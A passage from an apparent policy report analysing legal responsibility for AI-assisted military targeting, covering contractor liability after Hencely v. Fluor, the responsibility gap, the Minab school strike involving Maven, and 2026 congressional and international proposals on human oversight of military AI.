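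| Outdated database: the building had been a depot five years earlier | The armed force that keeps the database | The companies have a good defence unless they had agreed to check the age of the data |
| Hurried review: the analyst had 20 seconds | Whoever set the pace, and to a lesser extent the analyst | Criminal guilt becomes possible if someone knew that such reviews missed civilian sites and ordered them anyway |

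The state is likely to be responsible in most of these cases. Its defence is strongest when the fault lies in the training data, because staff who relied on a well-tested model and checked its output may have taken every feasible precaution.

Real failures often combine several faults. If the database entry was old and the analyst had only 20 seconds to review it, the database's managers can rightly say that a proper review would have caught the error, and the analyst can rightly reply that a properly maintained database wouldn't have contained it. Both are still at fault. But a criminal court has to find enough fault in one person to convict, and each additional contributor makes that harder.

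### Suing a contractor in the United States

The clinic's families could not normally sue the US government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims against the government, but excludes those arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime. Companies that supply the armed forces do not automatically share this immunity, and have relied mainly on two defences that judges created.

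The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a Supreme Court decision of 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash in training, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The Pentagon's contract required it to open that way. The court held that a supplier escapes liability for a design defect if three conditions hold:

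1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew of in using that equipment.

The second defence comes from *Saleh v. Titan*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2009. Iraqis who said that contractors' employees had abused them at Abu Ghraib prison sued the companies that supplied interpreters and interrogators. The court barred claims over the work of a contractor "integrated into combatant activities over which the military retains command authority", whether or not the military had ordered the conduct. Under this rule, an AI company whose software formed part of a targeting cell could have expected protection even if it had built the software carelessly.

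The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), decided on 22 April. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for one of Fluor's subcontractors at an American base in Afghanistan detonated a suicide vest, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, was permanently disabled and sued Fluor under South Carolina law. The Army had concluded that Fluor was primarily responsible because it failed to supervise the man as its contract required. Lower courts blocked the suit under a rule like the one in *Saleh*.

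The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to let Hencely's suit proceed, holding that a contractor has no defence merely because the harm occurred in a war zone. State law gives way, at most, when people could reasonably regard the contractor's conduct as "the military's own conduct or decision" and a suit would conflict with that decision. The Court assumed without deciding that even this narrower protection exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) concludes that the ruling also overrides the Washington court's version of the rule, so *Saleh* no longer gives companies a general defence.

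Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought such suits would draw courts into reviewing military decisions. He argued that a contractor would defend itself by blaming the military, and that both sides would then seek sensitive documents and testimony from serving soldiers. This objection applies strongly to AI. A developer sued over the clinic would say that the brigade had lowered the threshold or rushed the review, and only classified records could prove it. The government could ask the court to exclude those records as state secrets, which might end the case.

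### How far these defences fit a general-purpose model

*Boyle* fits a language model less well than it fits a helicopter hatch. The Pentagon can specify which way a hatch opens, but nobody can specify each of the billions of parameters that determine how a model interprets a truck. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Hencely* that *Boyle* would generally not protect a supplier if the product was a "stock model" or if the customer's specifications did not address the defect. A commercial language model that the Pentagon buys is close to a stock product, because its developer chose the training data for customers in general.

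An accuracy requirement would not solve this for the developer. Suppose the contract requires at least 95% of the sites the model flags in tests to be military, and the model achieves 96%. The developer could argue that the government knowingly accepted some false alarms and that the clinic was one of them. The families could answer that the government specified only how often the model could be wrong, that it never asked for a model that mistakes clinics for depots, and that another model might have met the requirement without that weakness.

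An example in *Boyle* supports the families. If the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but lets the manufacturer decide how to build it, state law may still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can comply with both the contract and state law.

The defence fits much better where the Pentagon made the choice that caused the harm. If officials fixed the alert threshold in the contract, the integrator could say that it had only followed instructions. If the Pentagon ordered Google to remove a particular safety filter, as their contract reportedly allows, and a family sued over the missing filter, Google could argue that the government had ordered its removal. Google would still have to show that it had warned officials of the dangers it knew about. A developer that tells its customer where a model is unreliable therefore improves its legal position,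 even if the customer ignores the warning.

A developer with neither defence could still win. The families would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to strangers abroad and that its carelessness caused the deaths. The developer would reply that the commander's decision caused them. That reply is convincing if the commander studied independent evidence, but less so if the developer had sold the model as a substitute for that. No American court appears to have decided a claim against the developer of an AI model by victims of a strike.

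After *Hencely*, the families can't sue the government that chose to attack the clinic, but may be able to sue a company that had no say in the choice. A company could have to pay for harm that was mostly the brigade's fault, or refuse military work to avoid the risk. Contractors are reconsidering risk and pricing because of the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). If they charge the Pentagon more, taxpayers will bear some of the cost. But a developer has less reason to test how its model handles clinics if it can never be held liable.

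### Engineers who support operations

Company engineers are civilians, so an enemy may target them only while they take a direct part in the fighting. According to 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to harm the enemy militarily (or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects), would cause that harm directly, and is done in support of one side in the conflict. The United States does not accept all of this guidance.

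An engineer who trains a model in California months before a war is too remote from any attack to meet these conditions. An engineer at the brigade's headquarters probably does meet them if they retune the ranking to find one convoy that artillery will hit within the hour. Most work falls between these two cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that several former senior military officials now work for Palantir. Some have high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, where they keep the software running. General maintenance looks like support, but fixing a fault that is holding up a particular strike is harder to classify.

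An engineer who takes a direct part in hostilities also lacks a soldier's protection from prosecution for lawful acts of war. If the enemy captured her, it could try her under its own law for helping with an attack that a soldier could lawfully have carried out. Formal authorisation to accompany the force would entitle her to treatment as a prisoner of war, but would not make her a combatant. Even if she takes no direct part, she is in danger at a headquarters, because it is a lawful target and the enemy may attack it while she is inside.

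An engineer at home who makes an honest error in code does not commit a war crime. She could be guilty of assisting one if she knew that her work was helping others commit it, though some courts would require that she wanted to help. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act lets US courts try contractors' employees for serious crimes abroad, and military law can also apply to civilians who accompany a force in the field. Because guilt can depend on what an engineer knew, one who asks how a unit uses the ranking takes a legal risk that a colleague who doesn't ask avoids. A company can reduce this problem by giving its staff someone with clearance to report to, and by keeping a record when they do.

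Victims are more likely to sue a contractor than its employee, because the contractor has more money. In 2008 the Pentagon warned contractors that existing law held them accountable for their employees' negligence, and told them to research the law of the countries where they worked. The U.S. Supreme Court cited that warning when it rejected the contractor Fluor's claim to immunity.

### The responsibility gap

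Some philosophers think a learning machine can cause harm for which nobody is responsible in any full sense. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user can foresee or control.
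3. When such behaviour causes harm, it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for it.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. A programmer who told the army that the weapon might choose the wrong target has passed that risk on to the army. A commander can't fairly be blamed for a choice the weapon made, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

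The clinic differs from Sparrow's case because a person chose to attack it. There would be a responsibility gap only if the analyst and the commander could not have known that the ranking was wrong. The analyst could have known if she was able to open the video and see patients at the door. If she had only the model's summary and 20 seconds, it is more plausible that she could not have known, but whoever set that time limit had the foresight and control that Matthias requires for responsibility.

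Defenders of the commander's responsibility also argue that she only has to foresee that some civilian sites will be hit, not which ones. If tests show that 4% of the sites her brigade nominates with the model are civilian, and she attacks 200 nominated sites, she should expect to hit about eight civilian ones. She could not have predicted that the clinic would be among them. A driver who races through a town at night can't predict which pedestrian he will hit either, but people still blame him because he took a risk he had no right to take. The lack of a measured error rate would hardly excuse her more, since she would then have taken a risk of unknown size.

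But the risk is sometimes justified. If human analysts would have made more errors and the enemy was firing rockets at a city, the commander may have been right to use the model. In that case, eleven people died although nobody did anything wrong. Matthias's supporters would call this a responsibility gap. Their opponents would compare it to a well-aimed shell failing in flight and say that blame is out of place in both cases.

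Others reply that the institution remains responsible when no individual is to blame. A state can compensate the victims' families, admit the error and change its procedures without finding a guilty person. But a state can also refuse, and its courts may not hear the families' claims. This is a problem of enforcement and doesn't show that nobody owes the families anything.

The gap in criminal responsibility therefore seems real, though machines did not create it. Any law that requires a guilty mind will leave honest mistakes unpunished, including those of an analyst using a paper map. Learning models make honest mistakes easier, because each person involved can sincerely say she trusted a system others had tested.

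In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame can fall on the wrong person. She compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the system and its makers instead of a driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The Army board that wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer after the 2003 shootdown came close to repeating this pattern.

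In the brigade, the analyst is at risk of being blamed. The software's log may record to the second when she accepted the clinic as a target, but nobody wrote down the remark at a meeting that left her so little time to decide. An investigator who starts from the log will therefore find her before the person who made that remark.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 raises most of these issues. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, ordered an investigation in March. Investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing, but officials involved say it has been nearly complete for months. No report appears to have been published by early December.

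The unnamed officials described many small failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. The outdated record of the site went into Maven uncorrected, and the school was later among the targets recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes, the Los Angeles Times reports.

The Pentagon's civilian harm teams also did not review the school, although their reviews had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The reviews were never mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

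Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026) cites a more serious allegation from CNN that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated targeting data. If that is right, it matters a great deal for criminal guilt, because someone who ignores a warning knows of the risk. But a general notice that some records were old would be much weaker evidence of recklessness than a note about the school building.

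The role of AI remains unproven. The reported over-reliance on Maven is a finding about what staff expected of the software, and it fits at least three different events:

- A model ranked or recommended the school on the basis of the old record.
- A model compared the record with other intelligence and missed the contradiction.
- No model assessed the record, and staff mistook the lack of a warning for a successful check.

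In the last case, no model produced a wrong output about the school, but the staff's trust in the software still contributed to the deaths. NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026) quotes a former CIA director who said he believed a human had made the decision, "helped by AI with targeting", but it gives no evidence for this. His remark is compatible with all three possibilities.

Several kinds of record could settle the matter:

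- Maven's logs for the site would show which algorithms processed it, in which versions, and any score, ranking or warning they produced.
- The database's edit history would show who last confirmed the entry, and from what images.
- The target file would contain the nomination, the check against the no-strike list, the legal advice and the estimate of civilian harm.
- Access records would show who opened the underlying images, and for how long.
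- Contracts and training materials would show whether anyone had told staff that Maven checked the age of its data.

Palantir's liability would depend mostly on the contracts and training materials. Two people familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it. If the Pentagon never specified how Maven should handle old records, *Boyle* might give Palantir little protection, as in the opinion's air conditioner example. The families would still have to prove that Palantir had a duty to check the records, which the company says was never its job. Training slides could help the families if they promised such a check, or Palantir if they warned users to do it themselves.

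A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a second site. The mission said the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". The Hindustan Times notes that the mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike killing* reports that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the finding and said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

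The article *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود* in Kayhan, a hardline Iranian newspaper, quotes the mission as finding that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. If the quotation is accurate, the finding is easier to apply to a country than to a person. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, and other officials approved targets in 2026. A finding against the United States can combine what they all knew, but a prosecutor would need one person who knew of the risk and went ahead.

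As of early December, no discipline or criminal charge over the strike appears to have been made public, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. More than 40 senators asked Hegseth in March whether the military had used AI in targeting and had prepared a no-strike list, and Truthout reports that they received no substantive reply. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) describes a resolution to impeach Hegseth that Representative Thomas Massie introduced in September. One article of impeachment connects the strike to Hegseth's cuts in civilian protection and his removal of senior military lawyers.

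Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Al-Ahed News' *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*. The outlet is partisan and does not identify the courts, and the US government's immunity would be an obstacle to any claim against it. An Iranian embassy has blamed the two most senior officers of the ship it says launched the missiles, and in November it threatened to find them. A ship's crew normally fires such missiles at coordinates others have chosen, so this is the kind of blame Elish describes. The officers were close to the launch but probably had little chance to learn that the target was a school.

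Publishing the investigation might not lead to punishment either. In December the Army finished a separate inquiry into an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. The inquiry recommended no discipline. An official said it had examined facts and circumstances, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of investigation (Associated Press' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*). If Cooper's investigators had a similar assignment, they could explain how the school became a target without deciding whether anyone should lose a command or face trial.

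## Proposals in law and policy for dividing authority

In June and July 2026, members of Congress proposed several laws that would establish before a strike who is responsible for it and what records the force must keep. Researchers and governments have made other proposals for military units and international standards. Each proposal would give some of the seven powers over a model to a different holder. The cases of the Minab school, the Navy's mine hunters and the purchased phone records help to show whether those changes would be useful.

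### The Senate committee's rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. It approved the draft in June by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the main provisions on AI:

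- Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.
- The senior review under Directive 3000.09 would become a legal requirement.
- The Pentagon's test director must ensure that systems work in realistic conditions.
- A single repository would hold reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
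- Nobody may use AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The provision on the senior review could matter most, because the Pentagon could no longer rewrite the review by itself. Its Barrier Removal Board could not waive the review either, because the board may waive only the department's own rules.

The committee took most of its wording from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

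The present review requires three signatures at each of its two stages. Under the Coons-Reed bill, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would verify a system alone before development, and would only have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The current Under Secretary, Emil Michael, is also responsible for the Barrier Removal Board. A bill meant to strengthen the review could therefore leave it to an official whose job includes speeding up approvals. Liang describes the committee's version as codifying the existing process, so that version may have kept the other signatures.

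Under the Coons-Reed bill, each approval, called a verification, would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". The Navy could probably have retrained its mine-hunting model every few days under one verification, which would keep updates fast. But the same verification might also cover an unchanged model moved to new waters, and the false alarms began after such a move. The bill requires monitoring for such changes, but a change would not automatically end the verification.

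The Coons-Reed bill also leaves unclear whether the brigade's site-ranking model would need verification. It extends the review from weapons to any "artificial intelligence capability", which seems to include the model. But it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The brigade's lawyers could say that this describes the model exactly. Their opponents could answer that the bill introduces its exceptions as categories of autonomous weapon, so those exceptions can't cover a model that isn't a weapon. Because the list of exceptions is badly drafted, a court or a Pentagon lawyer would have to decide between these readings.

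The bill would also give legislators a direct role in some approvals. The Pentagon could field a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the defence secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notified the defence committees, and none of them objected within 30 days. This committee veto may be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by its own vote, and a committee is only part of a chamber. Officials might still respect an objection because the committees influence their budget.

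### Surveillance and the developers' contracts

The Coons-Reed bill forbids the Pentagon from using AI to track or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used". The ban appears to cover the office that bought a year of phone location records. But the same sentence exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", and the office's lawyers think the purchase was lawful. If they are right, the ban may not stop the project.

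Senator Adam Schiff's rival bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4697, is much stricter. It prohibits using AI to infer where anyone in the United States is or has been, including from a data broker's records, unless there is an individual court order or warrant, or the Constitution or federal law requires the use. The office could not meet the last condition by showing that no law forbade its project. Such a broad rule might also block a search for a real spy whose name the office did not yet know.

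Either ban would affect developers' contracts without negotiation. OpenAI and Google allow the Pentagon to use their models for lawful purposes, so the contracts would not permit a use that Congress prohibits. This approach addresses the complaint that a company should not make public policy through its terms of service, but it would not give the company a way to detect a breach.

The committee's text also would not have settled Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the text forbids lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon already uses that standard, which does not require a person to choose each target.

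### What happened to the authorisation bill

The House passed its own version on 22 July. Liang describes the House committee's text as sparer. It requires the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more decisions to the department. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee's text also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for approving and deploying models faster.

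The Senate did not begin debating its version of the defense policy bill that summer. A vote to start failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democrats had written most of the bill's AI rules, but they blocked it because they objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget. The House arranged to attach its version to a disputed voting bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

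In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with negotiation and passage still to come. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. No compromise text or final vote appears to have been published by early December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the new Congress will have to start again.

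Most of the committee's rules set out who must check a system and what they must record, and legislators can write such rules without knowing how to train a model. Some people still doubt that legislators know enough about AI to write rules that will last. A law that names a technique or sets an accuracy figure could be out of date within a year, and the bill's confused exceptions support this worry. Legislators also need to pay for the checks. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test director's office by two-thirds, although the bill gives that office more to do.

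### A designated commander

S. 4697 would require the defense secretary to identify a "designated commander" as accountable for each engagement, or class of engagements, in which certain weapons use AI. The commander would be accountable however much AI helped to choose the target, and would have to "exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

The bill attaches several duties to this role and to the systems involved:

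- The commander must independently review and analyse any use of force against targets nobody had authorised before, or any major widening of the area or set of targets.
- The system must stay within limits on time, place and type of target, and may not widen them without explicit human authorisation.
- It must stop an engagement that it can't complete within those limits until people have reassessed it.
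- The force must keep records of the target data, the decision logic and what the operators did, including who the designated commander was.

After a strike like the one on Minab, investigators could use these records to identify the accountable officer and compare the system's reasoning with what its operators did. An analyst who accepted a ranking in ten seconds would also be less likely to take all the blame, because the force would already have named someone more senior as accountable.

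But the designated commander may be too senior. The definition specifies the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. In the war with Iran, that could have been Admiral Brad Cooper, whose forces struck about 340 targets a day, too many for him to study each one. He could have approved a class of engagements, such as attacks on Revolutionary Guards compounds, but he would then have exercised his "ultimate discretion" without learning that one building had a playground. Because the definition includes administrative authority, the commander could even be an officer who equips and trains the unit but does not direct its attacks.

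A better rule would name the officer who approves the particular target, and require that this officer can see the evidence and refuse. More senior commanders would remain accountable for the pace they set and the number of staff they provide. The bill makes the commander accountable "under applicable military and international laws", so a prosecutor would still have to prove the knowledge, intent or negligence that those laws require. This responds to an objection commanders may raise, that naming one person will make them hesitate or lead to punishment for an error nobody could have foreseen.

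S. 4697 covers weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", and its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes cueing targets to an operator. The bill may still not cover the brigade's ranking, because the software does not engage targets itself. Coverage could depend on whether the Pentagon treats the ranking and the artillery that acts on it as one system. Even if it does, the bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, so the ranking would need records and a designated commander but not a senior official's approval.

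S. 4697 is stricter than the Coons-Reed bill about changes to approved systems. A variant would need a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differed materially from those already approved. Testing "may" also examine whether operators have time to reject a recommendation, but the bill doesn't require this. The Armed Services Committee chose to build on the Coons-Reed bill and one by Senator Mark Kelly, and there appears to have been no later vote on S. 4697 itself.

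### A second source for AI-generated targets

The U.S. House's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) responds more directly to over-reliance on software. Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced it in July with the Republican Tom Barrett and two other members. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), for the first five years commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt.

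For the walled depot, this could mean an analyst watching video from a daylight drone flight herself. The rule might not have helped at Minab. Even if a model generated the target, which is unproven, a commander could have checked it against the outdated database, a source without AI, and found that they agreed. The second source needs to be recent and independent of whatever the model used.

Checking every target would also take time. If each check took an analyst one hour, 340 targets a day would require 34 analysts working ten-hour shifts, and the 1,000 targets of the war's first day would require 100. That is a heavy demand on one headquarters, but not on a military in which more than 100,000 people use Maven. Commanders could also prepare many of the first day's checks before a war began. An hour-long check is much harder to justify for a moving rocket launcher, because the delay may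 mean losing the target.

### Certification, officers and incident reports

Congress can require a review, but it can't monitor how a brigade uses a model's ranking of possible targets day to day. Probasco and colleagues, in their 2025 study of decision aids for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommend regularly certifying units that use these aids in lethal operations. An outside evaluator, rather than the brigade, could run the certification exercise and plant civilian sites in it. Units that passed could use the ranking to nominate targets, while those that failed could use it only to plan drone flights. The evaluator and the commander would then share the power to decide which tasks a unit may use the ranking for.

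Certification might have exposed the weakness of the Patriot crews' training before 2003, but only if the evaluators had included the system's known errors in the exercise.

Staff change often and a brigade in combat can't leave to take an examination, so evaluators could certify most units before deployment and use short exercises afterwards. They should never put false entries in a live target list, since someone might attack one.

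A responsible-AI officer in each unit would provide more continuous oversight. An officer inside the brigade could notice that the cell had started copying the top five sites into its nominations and ask who had approved the new use. The British officers under JSP 936, by contrast, only check that procedures exist.

This officer would work for the commander whose decisions they might question, so they would need a way to report concerns outside the brigade. The officer should not be able to stop a strike, because that would create a second commander. Finding enough qualified people may be the harder problem. Even the Pentagon office that helps teach the responsible-AI guidelines was short of staff in February, and many units would probably give the title to someone who already had a full-time job.

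Incident reports to a higher authority would let one brigade learn from another's mistakes. If an analyst noticed that the model had ranked a bakery as a depot, her report could warn every unit with the same model. Both chambers' versions of the authorisation bill would set up some form of incident reporting, and S. 4697 would give the test director a central repository.

A rule that requires units to report only system failures could miss the Minab school case if staff wrongly took the lack of a warning about the school to mean that a check had been done. Units should also report harm or near misses that happened because people misunderstood what the software did.

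Units may hide incidents that could damage their commander's career. A military reporting system could partly address this by protecting people who report honest mistakes, while leaving serious misconduct to investigators. Civil aviation in the United States has a similar arrangement, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty. Secrecy may also prevent the developer from seeing the reports it needs to correct a model. The armed force could give the full report to cleared staff at the developer, or send the company a version without locations and sources.

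### International commitments

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision aids as well as weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it. Its ten measures call on them to:

1. have their armed forces adopt principles for responsible AI;
2. take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep its use lawful;
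3. have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses;
4. minimise unintended bias;
5. ensure that staff take appropriate care;
6. use methods, data and documentation that their own defence staff can audit;
7. train users and approving officials, partly to reduce automation bias;
8. give systems explicit, well-defined uses;
9. test systems within those uses throughout their lives;
10. build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that misbehaves.

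The third measure would make the most difference to the brigade. A ranking that feeds target nominations is a high-consequence use, and the United States could close this gap in Directive 3000.09 without waiting for Congress or another country.

No state has to do any of this, because the declaration is not legally binding and creates no inspectors. The auditing measure gives access only to a state's own defence staff, so it would not help the Minab families see Maven's logs. Supporters can answer that many governments would have refused a binding text, and that a public promise gives legislators and allies something specific to ask about. For example, an ally that shares targets with the United States could reasonably ask which senior official had approved the software that ranked those targets.

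States have negotiated over autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. The UN's leadership wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security reports that the talks had not produced one, partly because governments disagree about definitions. The talks concern weapons, so a treaty might not apply to a ranking that an AI model produces for an analyst.

The UN General Assembly opened a discussion of military AI as a whole with a resolution in December 2024. States sent the secretary-general their views in 2025, and a second resolution late that year provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. These discussions can cover decision aids, but they don't oblige anyone to change how they approve or use them.

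Outside the UN, 35 of the 85 governments at a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed non-binding principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China did not endorse them.

Governments have a serious reason to resist detailed international rules. They can count an opponent's missiles by satellite but can't see the alert thresholds in its AI models, and revealing their own thresholds could help an enemy hide. They could still publish who approves a decision aid, which tests it must pass and how they investigate civilian harm, without revealing how to deceive the model.

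The table compares these proposals by the power each would change. None of them would give the developer more authority than it has now.

| Power | Proposals that would change it | Who would gain authority |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping the model's behaviour | The Senate committee's rules and S. 4697, through requirements for records and controls | Congress, over the design of the systems covered |
| Setting contract terms | Statutory bans on particular uses, indirectly | Congress |
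| Approving fielding | The Senate committee's rules, the Coons-Reed bill, S. 4697 and the Political Declaration | Congress over the procedure, and senior officials over each system |
| Permitting a given task | Unit certification and responsible-AI officers | Evaluators outside the unit, and an adviser inside it |
| Acting on an output | S. 4697's designated commander and the House bill's second source | A named senior officer, and whoever supplies the independent evidence |
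| Withdrawing the model | Unit certification | Evaluators, if they can suspend a unit's permission |
| Investigating failures | Records and incident reports | The test director or another authority above the unit |
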